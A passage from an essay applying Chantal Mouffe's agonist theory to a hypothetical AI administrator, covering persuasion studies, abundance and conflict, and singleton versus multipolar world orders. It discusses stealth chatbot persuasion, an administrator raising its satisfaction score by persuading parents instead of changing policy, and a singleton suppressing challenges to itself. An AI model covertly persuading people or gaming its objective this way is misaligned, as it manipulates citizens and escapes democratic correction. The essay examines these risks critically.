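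These modest, short-lived effects are typical. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. In their own experiments, they found no evidence that combining or repeating treatments made the effects much larger or more lasting. Lira Luttges and colleagues hope that repeated conversations with AI might do better, but have not tested this.

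People can also warm to each other without AI. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that discussion raised sympathy for the other side by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, though by less when the two people disagreed. In Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), Americans from opposite parties described their perfect day to each other. Their hostility fell sharply, but the effect was gone within three months.

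More importantly for Mouffe's purposes, Santoro and Broockman found no improvement, even straight after the conversations, across a broad range of attitudes relevant to democratic accountability. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes a similar result for a beer advert in which political opponents build a bar together. Watching it made people much less hostile to the other party but hardly changed their anti-democratic attitudes. Mouffe asks adversaries to be willing to let each other win, and a person can like her opponents more without becoming any more willing to do that.

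### What AI persuasion can do

An administrator might try to change people's positions instead of their feelings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI moved opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the questions and researched them in advance. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7p.

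The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. But when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

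Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that stealth persuasion worked far less well than open persuasion. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people assigned to the stealth chatbot never encountered its argument. As a group, those assigned to it also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

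Citizens could not switch to another administrator, and one that handled their jobs, schools and benefits would have many more chances to present an argument to them. Those extra chances might not help it much, however, because Velez and his colleagues found that the effect was no larger among the people they predicted would encounter the argument most often.

None of these researchers tried to change which side a person belongs to. Velez's team chose basic income partly because few Americans hold settled views on it. The cooling that Kim's team measured came closest to a change of loyalty, but it did not last. For now, an administrator would probably have to keep influencing its citizens indefinitely to weaken their political loyalties.

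### If a government could reshape loyalties

Suppose an administrator did learn to do this, and its objective was the share of New York parents content with the admission rule. With *w* at 0.5, 55% are content and 45% would prefer 0.7. Changing *w* to 0.7 would lower the score to 45%. Persuading a third of the objectors would raise it to 70% without moving any child to another school. Designers could make the system use the opinions parents held before it talked to them, which would remove the incentive to persuade them. But the system would then ignore any parent who had honestly changed their mind.

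On Mouffe's account, all politics shapes what people want, and she wants left-wing populists to win over voters who now support the right. So she cannot object to a government merely because it has shaped what people want. But a party that tries to win people's loyalty has rivals who can talk to the same voters, and those voters can remove it from office. An administrator that shapes people's loyalties and then judges its own success by them has no such rivals and cannot be voted out.

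Whether reshaping loyalties answers her objection or confirms it depends partly on which loyalties change. Suppose people rate their own side at 80 and their opponents at 30, a gap of 50 points. The gap falls to 40 if they come to rate either their opponents at 40 or their own side at 70, so a system that minimised affective polarisation would have no reason to prefer one change over the other. If people warm to their opponents enough, the two camps get on well and can still fight over *w*. A government that achieved this would have answered part of the objection, provided the camps also accepted each other's right to win. If people's attachment to their own side weakens to the same extent, no camps remain. When nobody cares enough about family choice to give up an evening for it, nobody will challenge the weight of 0.5, even if the law allows a vote every year.

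A defender of the optimiser may ask what is wrong with persuading people out of their loyalties if everyone is content. People who leave a violent movement are often grateful to whoever talked them out of it, so losing a loyalty is not always a harm. It matters whether they knew who was persuading them and whether their old side had a chance to reply. The evidence is mildly encouraging, because the kind of persuasion that works is open, which also lets the other side know what it has to answer. But a volunteer with a leaflet could hardly answer 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so the camps would need AI advocates that the administrator did not control.

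If Spinoza was right, an administrator could displace party loyalties only with a stronger loyalty, perhaps to itself. Citizens would then identify with one another because they were all devoted to it, much as Freud thought soldiers do because they are all devoted to their general. They would form a side opposed to anyone who still objected to the administrator's rule.

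## Would abundance end political antagonism?

An AI administrator might not need its citizens' devotion if it could make them so rich that they had little left to fight about. People hoped that abundance would bring peace long before computers existed.

### From Hume to Keynes

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a world where nature gives people everything they could want without any work. He thought nobody there would invent property, because anyone who lost a thing could take another just as good. People already treat air this way. Rawls (1999) drew on Hume in *A Theory of Justice* to describe the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people can cooperate and need rules for sharing what they produce. One of these is moderate scarcity, where cooperation benefits people but never yields as much as they ask for.

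In *Socialism*, Friedrich Engels found a political version of this hope in the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, who expected rule over people to turn into "an administration of things". When work yields barely more than people need to survive, Engels argued, most people must labour nearly all the time, and a small class that does not have to labour governs them. The state exists to hold the workers down. Engels believed that modern industry could already produce enough for everyone, so once the workers took it over on behalf of society, there would be no class left to hold down and the state would die out.

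In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher and the struggle for subsistence would be over, or nearly so. Average incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen into that range, but political antagonism persists in both countries.

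None of the four writers relied on abundance alone. Hume noticed that the poets' golden age was also free of avarice, ambition and cruelty, and he ranked this above its rivers of milk and wine. Rawls's circumstances of justice include conflicting plans of life and different religious and political beliefs, as well as scarcity. He thought the ideals of saints and heroes could be as hard to reconcile as any other interests. Engels thought the workers had to take over industry first. Keynes assumed that there would be no important wars, and he listed avoiding war and civil strife among the things that would determine how soon abundance arrived. A country may therefore have to reduce its conflicts before it can become rich enough to test whether abundance would end them.

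Saint-Simon's phrase also sounds gentler than his plans were. The American socialist Hal Draper objects that Saint-Simon, like other early socialists, envisaged a thoroughly authoritarian state under another name. Engels records that Saint-Simon wanted bankers to direct all production by regulating credit. According to *Whither the State?*, Marx and Engels had two ideas about abolishing the state. One was to transform public participation and representation so that the state would no longer be a force alien to society. The other was to gradually replace government with purely administrative functions. An AI administrator could bring about the administrative change without the democratic one. Administering things also usually involves making decisions about people. Filling a reservoir, for example, means moving the families who live in the valley.

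### What AI leaders promise

People who run AI companies often predict abundance, but most of them say far more about wealth than about conflict. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that work would become optional and money irrelevant, which leaves open what people would quarrel about. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy people could in theory have anything else, but he added in brackets that this also required "good governance".

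Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *Wired* in 2025 that nearly free energy would make it cheap to desalinate seawater, so access to water would stop being a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what another loses. This is plausible, and water is a good that technology can make more plentiful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more doubtful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty but sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace or democracy in the same way, because both sides in a conflict can use it.

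The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would give life meaning once technology had solved every practical problem. He assumes that people have already developed superintelligence safely and govern it well, so he does not argue that abundance would solve the political problem. He also discusses the wish to have more than others, which could keep people striving after they had everything else.

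### Quarrels that do not need scarcity

An agonist would answer that scarcity is only one cause of antagonism. Summarising her book with Laclau, Mouffe writes that the permanent possibility of antagonism helps to "foreclose the possibility of a society beyond division and power". Laclau and Mouffe gave up the Marxist hope of a reconciled society for this reason, which does not depend on how much a society produces. If any difference between groups can turn hostile, groups could still become enemies over religion, language or nationality after a government had ended poverty.

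Hume observes in *Of Parties in General* that two men travelling in opposite directions can easily pass each other if the road is broad enough, but two men reasoning from opposite religious principles clash although there is room for both. He also describes a grudge between two Roman tribes, the Pollia and the Papiria. The Pollia had voted to kill the men of Tusculum and sell their families into slavery. The Tusculans later voted with the Papiria, and for nearly three hundred years hardly any candidate from the Pollia won the Papiria's support, though there was no new injury. In a 1767 passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Adam Ferguson on Factional Quarrels*, Hume's contemporary Adam Ferguson wrote that people form parties and quarrel "without any material subject of controversy".

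Hume considered factions based on interest the most reasonable and excusable kind. If he was right, abundance might remove the quarrels that people can settle by compromise and leave the rest. But his examples show only that people can fight over almost anything, not that they would fight as often or as hard if nobody were poor. In one of these examples, the Papiria took their revenge by voting, which is enough to make them adversaries in Mouffe's sense.

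### What AI could not multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth cannot give everyone "positional goods", whose value to one person depends on how many others have them. Some other goods are scarce because only one exists, or because two people cannot both decide the same question.

| Good | What AI could supply | What would stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
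| Food, energy, medicine | Far more, at far lower cost | Little, apart from some raw materials |
| Status | New contests to win | First place in any one of them |
| Particular land | Good homes elsewhere | The valley where one's parents are buried |
| Authority over children | A patient tutor for every child | The final say over what a child learns |
| Sacred places | Perfect copies | The place itself |
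| Control of the AI | A capable assistant for everyone | The power to set the objective that binds everyone |

Some of these scarcities are less severe than they look. People can care about different contests, so a chess champion need not envy a neighbour with a bigger garden. Much of the conflict over school places in New York comes from the gap between good and bad schools, which AI tutors might narrow. Parents who only want good teaching would then stop caring about catchment areas, but supporters of socially mixed schools would still care about which children are taught together.

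Disputes over sacred places are harder to settle through abundance. In 1992 a Hindu crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in the Indian town of Ayodhya, on a site that many Hindus believe to be the birthplace of the god Ram. About 2,000 people died in the riots that followed. Income per head in India had more than tripled by 2019, when the Supreme Court gave the site to the Hindu side and ordered the authorities to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. Officials could easily find five acres, but both sides had been fighting for that particular site. No major violence followed the ruling, so people can sometimes settle even disputes like this peacefully, though India's Muslims, as a minority, were in a weak position to resist.

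### Ten times richer, in the same order

Suppose three families earn 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 dollars a year, and each would pay up to 30% of its income to rent the only house beside a lake. Their highest bids would be 6,000, 15,000 and 30,000 dollars, so the richest family gets the house for just over 15,000. Now suppose AI raises every income tenfold while the prices of ordinary goods stay the same.

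| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest family's income | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of a 10,000-dollar operation, as a share of that income | 50% | 5% |
| Poorest family's highest bid for the house | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Rent the richest family pays | Just over 15,000 | Just over 150,000 |
| Gap between richest and poorest incomes | 80,000 | 800,000 |

The poorest family has gained a great deal. An operation that would have cost half a year's income now costs less than three weeks' income. But the family is no closer to affording the house, and the gap in money between it and the richest family is ten times as wide. The wider gap matters if money can buy newspapers or politicians.

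How much better off the family feels depends on how far people judge their income by comparison with others. A simple invented formula makes this precise:

satisfaction = log *y* − *r* log *m*

where *y* is the family's income, *m* is the average income, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on comparison. With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold rise for everyone adds 1 to the first term and takes away *r*, so each family gains 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0, it enjoys the full benefit. If *r* is 0.6, it enjoys 40% of it, and if *r* is 1, it gains nothing at all.

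Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from needs they satisfy only by being above their neighbours, and he conceded that the wish for superiority "may indeed be insatiable". Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure that wish by asking 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000; in the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% turned down the second world, where everyone was richer.

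In a similar survey, only a third of respondents would rather earn 50,000 dollars and be ahead of others than earn 100,000 and be behind, but nearly half chose to be ahead when the incomes were 200,000 and 400,000. Concern for rank may therefore grow once people have enough to live on. However, *Mea Culpa*, a blog post about this research, notes that Solnick and Hemenway found in 2005 that respondents' own income made no significant difference to their answers. Rank mattered least for things such as health and safety, and most for things such as attractiveness and intelligence. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed a large German sample and found that people cared most about rank in household income and their children's IQ. An AI tutor could make every child cleverer without giving these parents the higher rank they want for their own children.

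Rivalry for rank can also lead people to keep working long hours when abundance would allow the fifteen-hour week that Keynes had hoped for. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked university students to choose between more income and shorter hours. The share choosing income was 36% when the choice did not affect how they compared with others and 47% when it did.

All these choices were hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed, and that people's actual behaviour shows that they care about real income, not relative income. *Income and Happiness in the United States* instead uses data on how happy people are. When it compares people with others of their own age, real and relative income both matter, but relative income matters more. That would suggest an *r* above one half but below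 1, so a tenfold rise would make people happier, though by less than one might expect from its size.

### Growth, values and zero-sum thinking

The best evidence for the optimists comes from research on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group gains only at another's expense. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents, asking, for example, whether one ethnic group gets richer only at the expense of others. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more zero-sum thinking. The average was 0.51, and people whose families had moved up the income ranking over the generations scored lower. In a separate survey covering 72 countries, people also thought in less zero-sum terms if their economy had grown faster during their first twenty years, after allowing for when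 and where they were born.

If the families in the example keep their ranks, none of them moves up, so the American result gives no reason to expect a change. The result from 72 countries does, because every family would have grown up while the economy was expanding rapidly. Both findings are correlations, and neither measures enmity. A man can believe that imports eliminated his town's jobs and still accept that free traders may win an election.

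Growth also seems slow to erase the effects of past domination. Respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor (including those interned or held in indentured labour) scored 0.08 higher on zero-sum thinking, or about 40% of a standard deviation. People who grew up in counties where slaves made up more of the population in 1860 also scored higher, although American incomes have risen more than tenfold since then. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that zero-sum thinking can outlast the conditions that produced it. They also found that zero-sum thinkers favour more redistribution and tighter immigration rules. If growth weakened zero-sum thinking, voters might quarrel less over immigrants but also be less willing to support redistributing the wealth from AI if it went mainly to a few owners.

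The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in material security take it for granted and give priority to self-expression and a say in decisions. He asked people to rank four goals, and called those who put order and stable prices first "materialists" and those who put free speech and more say in government first "postmaterialists". In six West European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in 1970–71, but by the mid-2000s the two groups were about equal. Critics such as Harold Clarke objected that the answers partly tracked inflation, because the list mentioned prices but not jobs. However, the gap between generations was large and persisted as people aged.

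Wanting "more say" is one of the things that defines a postmaterialist, which is a problem for anyone who expects rich citizens to leave government to an administrator. Conflict also persisted. In 2016 Inglehart and Pippa Norris reported that non-economic issues had overtaken economic ones in Western party manifestos since the 1980s. They explained support for populists largely as a backlash by older and less educated voters against postmaterialist values. On their account, prosperity changed what people fought about and helped to create one of the sides, the postmaterialists.

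### Data centres and the transition

AI would have to produce the abundance first, and that takes land, water and electricity in particular places. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

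Residents of these towns could vote against a data centre and still welcome abundance, because they would bear the costs at once, while most of the benefits would go to other people or arrive later. The votes do suggest that the transition to abundance will produce new conflicts over land and water, even if its supporters are right about life after scarcity. Voting also gave the residents a legitimate way to win. An AI administrator that chose sites by maximising total welfare might well have overruled them, as it would the people beside the river.

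### Does wealth make it easier to lose?

Abundance might be politically valuable without ending conflict if it made people more willing to treat opponents as adversaries. There is good evidence that this is easier in rich countries. In 2003 James Fearon and David Laitin estimated that having $1,000 less income per head was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Once they controlled for income, more ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have one. That counts against any agonist who thinks difference alone is dangerous, though not against Mouffe's weaker claim that it can become dangerous. But Fearon and Laitin thought income mattered mainly because richer states have better police and roads, so wealth may keep the peace by making rebellion harder rather than by making opponents more tolerant.

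Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, the year before its coup. One explanation they offered is that people in a rich country can accept losing an election because they still have plenty and would risk all of it by fighting. This fits Grant's finding that convergence between the main parties hardly helps radical parties while the economy grows.

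Abundance can ease quarrels over taxes or benefits, where money can soften a defeat. It does much less for a believer who holds a river sacred. It may also fail to settle conflicts over power. In *Of the Parties of Great Britain*, Hume wrote that without a difference of interest, parties of principle "could scarcely ever be dangerous or violent". But he meant an interest in the "trust and power" that the crown handed out, and AI could increase the power at stake without giving more people a share of it.

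People also need some power of their own to be adversaries. One of Rawls's circumstances of justice is that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment, and concluded that humans would owe them kindness but not justice. Citizens who lived entirely on payments from an AI administrator that no longer needed their work might end up in much the same position. They could be very comfortable, but they would avoid causing trouble only because they might lose everything by opposing the administrator.

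Whether abundance helps people treat their opponents as adversaries rather than enemies therefore depends partly on who can take it away. If the families beside the river keep their income however they vote on the dam, wealth makes it easier for them to fight, lose and try again. But if the administrator can stop the payments, they have more to lose by opposing the dam than they did when they were poor and lived on the fish they caught.

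## One global administrator or several rival powers?

A family that lost its income for opposing an AI administrator could move to another country, unless the same administrator governed there too. In the 2000s, when the United States had no rival of similar strength, Mouffe considered whether the world should have one supreme power or several, though she was writing about states rather than AI.

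### Mouffe's case for several powers

Mouffe argues against "cosmopolitan" theorists, who hope for a democracy of all humankind. She reasons that if every order is hegemonic, a world state could only be one power's hegemony over everybody else, whatever its supporters intended. It would impose Western institutions everywhere. People who rejected those institutions would have no legitimate way to oppose them, so their resistance would turn violent and attack the order itself. Mouffe makes the same claim about voters whose parties offer no alternative, and here she extends it to whole societies.

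Mouffe's remedy is to have several hegemonies instead of one, each a large regional power with its own values and institutions. She expects these powers to keep quarrelling but thinks they would be less likely to become enemies. They need not all be democracies, and she expected one of the powers to be China, "certainly not a democracy". In *Which world order*, Mouffe (2008) adds that societies without Western institutions may have other institutions that respect human dignity just as much.

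The idea comes from Schmitt. According to Telos Press' *Terror and Solidarity*, he suggested in 1952 that the Cold War might give way to several independent blocs. His model was the law between European states from about 1700 to 1914, which he credited with keeping their wars limited. But in that period the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, European powers conquered much of Africa and Asia, and the system ended in the First World War. Mouffe wants a version that is not centred on Europe.

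Mouffe warns that her model of democracy does not transfer directly to world politics. To explain why, she draws on the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who described three stages in relations between states. In the "polemical" stage, only force settles disputes. In the "agonistic" stage, states promise not to use force against each other and negotiate instead. In the "pacific" stage, a third party can make them keep their promises. Bobbio wanted to reach the pacific stage under a democratic world authority. Mouffe replies that any such authority would be the hegemon, and that the agonistic stage is the best the world can achieve.

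States belong to no political community that could share principles such as liberty and equality, so Mouffe thinks they can reach only "prudential agreements", which will always be precarious. The powers in her multipolar world are therefore rivals who have found it wiser not to fight, rather than adversaries in the sense she uses for domestic politics.

### A world ruled by reason

*Agonistic politics in a multipolar world* (Mouffe, 2010) also rejects the hope that reason could govern the world without anyone holding power. She thinks such a "Reign of Reason" would be a screen with some dominant power hidden behind it, and that this power would treat every disagreement as an illegitimate challenge.

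She does not apply this to AI, but one could. A global administrator would need an objective, and people in different places would want different ones. Mouffe cites the French philosopher François Jullien, who thinks that liberty is the ultimate value in Europe, while harmony is the ultimate value from India to China. An administrator deciding whether newspapers may mock a religion would allow it if it gave liberty a high weight and forbid it if it gave harmony a high weight. If an American or Chinese company had built the system and chosen the weight, the screen would be hiding a power in the way she describes.

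Designers could give each region its own weight. That would help with newspapers, though many people in each region would disagree with its weight. It would not help with rivers, migrants or carbon emissions, which cross borders and need a common rule. Her metaphor would also fit less well if the administrator chose its own objective, because there might then be no state behind the screen. People who disagreed would still have no legitimate way to replace the administrator.

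### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives the best-known case for a single power. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would each be a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

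A singleton's main advantage is that it can solve coordination problems, such as arms races. Suppose two powers, A and B, can each race to build a dominant AI or hold back. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by holding back. A singleton could forbid the race.

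A single global administrator might also prevent catastrophic misuse. Bostrom worries that one state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else. His later article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technologies that would let small groups kill on a huge scale. If a few people with an AI system could make a lethal virus, policing laboratories in nine regions would do little to protect them if a tenth region left its own unpoliced. This is a serious problem for Mouffe, who wants each region to decide for itself.

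A singleton could permit every difference except real opposition to itself. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable. Regions could keep their own laws, religions and schools, which would give Mouffe much of the variety she wants. But the machine would decide what counted as a threat. A region that built its own AI to avoid depending on the machine would be challenging its supremacy, and a singleton can by definition prevent such challenges.

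Bostrom warns that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. In a divided world, a badly governed state may lose out to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

Suppose, for illustration, that any administrator has a 10% chance of pursuing a terrible objective. If one governs the whole world, there is a 10% chance that everybody lives under a terrible one. If five independent administrators govern equal populations, there is a 41% chance that at least one is terrible, but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five are. The expected share of humanity under a terrible administrator is 10% in both cases. Having several still helps, because people under a terrible one have somewhere to flee to and an example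 to copy.

But several powers can go to war with each other. A 1% chance of catastrophic war each year adds up to 63% over a century, and even a 0.1% chance adds up to almost 10%. The five administrators might also fail together if their developers had used similar data and methods. Nobody knows the real figures, so the calculation cannot settle the choice between the two arrangements, but it shows that a small yearly risk of war could outweigh the benefit of having several powers.

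### Why rival AI powers might be enemies

Parties can accept losing an election because they expect another chance. Rival states often get another chance too, which gives them a reason to hold back, because if A races this year, B can retaliate next year. But that reason disappears if the winner of an AI race can dominate the loser for good. A would then have no retaliation to fear, and B, knowing this, might attack before A won.

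The administrators' objectives could make matters worse. A government that counted only its own residents scored the dam higher when the people it flooded lived across the border. Two administrators built on that principle would each treat the other's population as a source of burdens and opportunities. They might keep a treaty while it benefited them, but their objectives would give them no reason to accept a rival's right to prevail.

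Rival AI powers would not necessarily go to war. The United States and the Soviet Union treated each other as enemies for four decades without a direct war, largely because neither could win one. Rival AI powers might coexist in the same way if each could survive the other's best attempt to gain an advantage. It is not yet clear whether each will still be able to do so as AI develops.

### Hansen and Thaler on shared values

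Hansen (2014), in *Multipolarity or cosmopolitanism?*, uses Mouffe's own theory to criticise her. In Mouffe's work with Laclau, opponents can turn a universal value against the group that claims to represent it. Hansen thinks that when Mouffe writes about world politics, she uses "hegemony" to mean little more than domination. As a result, she treats human rights as belonging to the West, when her theory implies that the West has captured them and that others can take them back.

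He adds that a struggle for democracy will always make some enemies. Mouffe accepts this inside a country, so it cannot by itself justify giving up the same struggle abroad. He also sees no reason why antagonism should follow regional borders. A dissident in one region may have far more in common with a dissident in another than with her own rulers.

Suppose a regional administrator maximises harmony and counts a woman's complaint about her employer as a disturbance. Hansen would ask whether the administrator gives her liberty and equality, regardless of where those ideals originated. Mouffe's followers could reply that the people of the region should decide. Hansen has the better argument here, because the woman is one of those people. He accepts, however, that regional blocs may be the best arrangement for now, since no world institution has the democratic standing to intervene in everyone's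 name. He and Mouffe therefore disagree more about the eventual goal than about present policy.

Thaler (2010), in *The Illusion of Purity*, doubts that several powers can live together without a minimal morality, meaning some agreement about who may take part in the contest and what they may do to each other. Without it, he argues, violence always remains an option. He proposes human rights as the common standard, with a meaning that is settled for now but open to revision. He also thinks that preferring adversaries to enemies is already a moral judgement, so Mouffe cannot keep morality out of world politics as firmly as she would like. He warns that weaker powers could balance the United States only by rearming, probably with nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, every region would build the most powerful AI it could.

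Mouffe can reply that prudence is enough to support some rules. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, which shared very few political principles, agreed to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles. Together they destroyed 2,692, and inspectors from each side watched the other do it. The treaty was also as precarious as Mouffe would expect. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

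But prudence protects only those who can do some damage. The Soviet Union got a treaty because it had missiles, while a small country between two blocs, or a minority inside one, can make no comparable threat. Thaler's minimal morality matters most for them. *Hegemony, Sovereignty and Global Order*, a student thesis (Wijlhuizen, 2018), suggests that a balance of power could be the basis for a central legal order, because no state would be strong enough to force its reading of the rules on the rest. That might protect small countries, but it would do less for minorities whose own governments had helped to write the rules.

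### Does a single world power cause terrorism?

Mouffe's main evidence that a unipolar world is dangerous is the terrorism of the early 2000s, which she attributes to the lack of legitimate ways to oppose American power. Telos Press's essay disputes this explanation because national politics had not disappeared, and questions why British politics, for example, would have left anyone with no response but terrorism. It also objects that she treats terrorists as merely reacting to the world order and ignores their own political logic, including religious aims and antisemitism.

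History supports the objection. In the 1970s, when the world had two superpowers, the Red Army Faction in West Germany and the Red Brigades in Italy killed dozens of people, although both countries had competitive elections. A single world power may still lead more people to turn to violence, but terrorism clearly does not require one, and there is no good reason to expect it to stop when the number of powers rises.

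Thaler also asks how a democracy should treat a captured terrorist. If the terrorist is simply an enemy, it is hard to see what rules out torture. Mouffe does not want to allow torture, but Thaler argues that she can exclude it only by relying on norms that protect people whether or not they accept the rules of the contest. An AI administrator's opponents would need the protection of such norms too, since some of them would break its laws.

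### Who protects dissenters inside each region?

Mouffe says that people should decide how to organise their own societies, and that Westerners should not tell them how. This is a reasonable objection to a foreign army imposing a political system, but it does not help people whose own government never asks what they want. An administrator that watched everyone could also prevent anyone else from asking them.

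In 1939 Schmitt proposed that Germany lead a large European region from which outside powers would be excluded. Within a few years, Germany had conquered most of that region and was murdering its Jews. Mouffe intends nothing like this and would count such a regime as an enemy, but a rule against outside interference in any region would have protected it.

Agreements between rival powers have sometimes given dissenters something to cite against their governments. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to get other countries to recognise Europe's post-war borders, and in return accepted clauses on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to report violations, quoting a document their own governments had signed. The authorities jailed many of them, so the protection was weak, but without the agreement the dissidents would have had less to appeal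 to.

A right to leave might be the most useful protection. Regions could still disagree about liberty and harmony, as long as each let people go and some other region took them in. Governments with something to hide tend to resist such a right, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall. It also would not help someone who wants to stay, such as a believer whose sacred river runs through only that region.

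### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, spent part of 2026 looking for rules they could both accept. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already discussed AI guardrails once that year without signing anything. In September, officials held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the two countries' first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote at the time, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to talk about.

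After a summit in Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

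BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

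The United States and China remained rivals throughout. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

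These arrangements fit Mouffe's idea of prudential agreements well. Two powers with very different institutions accepted a few limits out of self-interest, without claiming to share any principles, and either can withdraw. But the arrangements fall short of Bobbio's agonistic stage because neither side has promised to settle its disputes without force. They also leave out everyone else, so they are closer to a bargain between two hegemons than to the many agreements Mouffe hoped for.

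The military understanding is especially vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. An officer is "involved" whether they spend ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets or a day checking it. Until the two sides specify how much involvement they mean, each could accuse the other of breaking the agreement, or break it without admitting it.

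### Three world orders compared

Bobbio's stages give a way to compare the main possibilities. In the narrow pact below, the powers would ban a short list of dangers, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and secret attempts to build a dominant system. They would inspect each other and let people leave, and each would decide everything else for itself.

| | One administrator | Several powers without rules | Several powers under a narrow pact |
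|---|---|---|---|
| Bobbio's stage | Pacific | Polemical | Agonistic |
| War and arms races | Unlikely, apart from revolts | A constant danger | Less likely while inspections work |
| Misuse by small groups | One authority can police every region | A region may shelter groups that harm its rivals | Regions police the listed dangers and check each other |
| A bad objective | Affects everyone, perhaps for good | Affects one region, but may start a war | Affects one region, which others can criticise |
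| Dissenters | Have nowhere to go | May escape, but look like foreign agents | May leave, but have little protection if they stay |

Having several powers without rules is the worst of the three arrangements, unless a single administrator turns out to be tyrannical. Mouffe does not recommend it, and her critics are right that adding more powers would not make any of them tolerant. Choosing between one administrator and a pact is harder.

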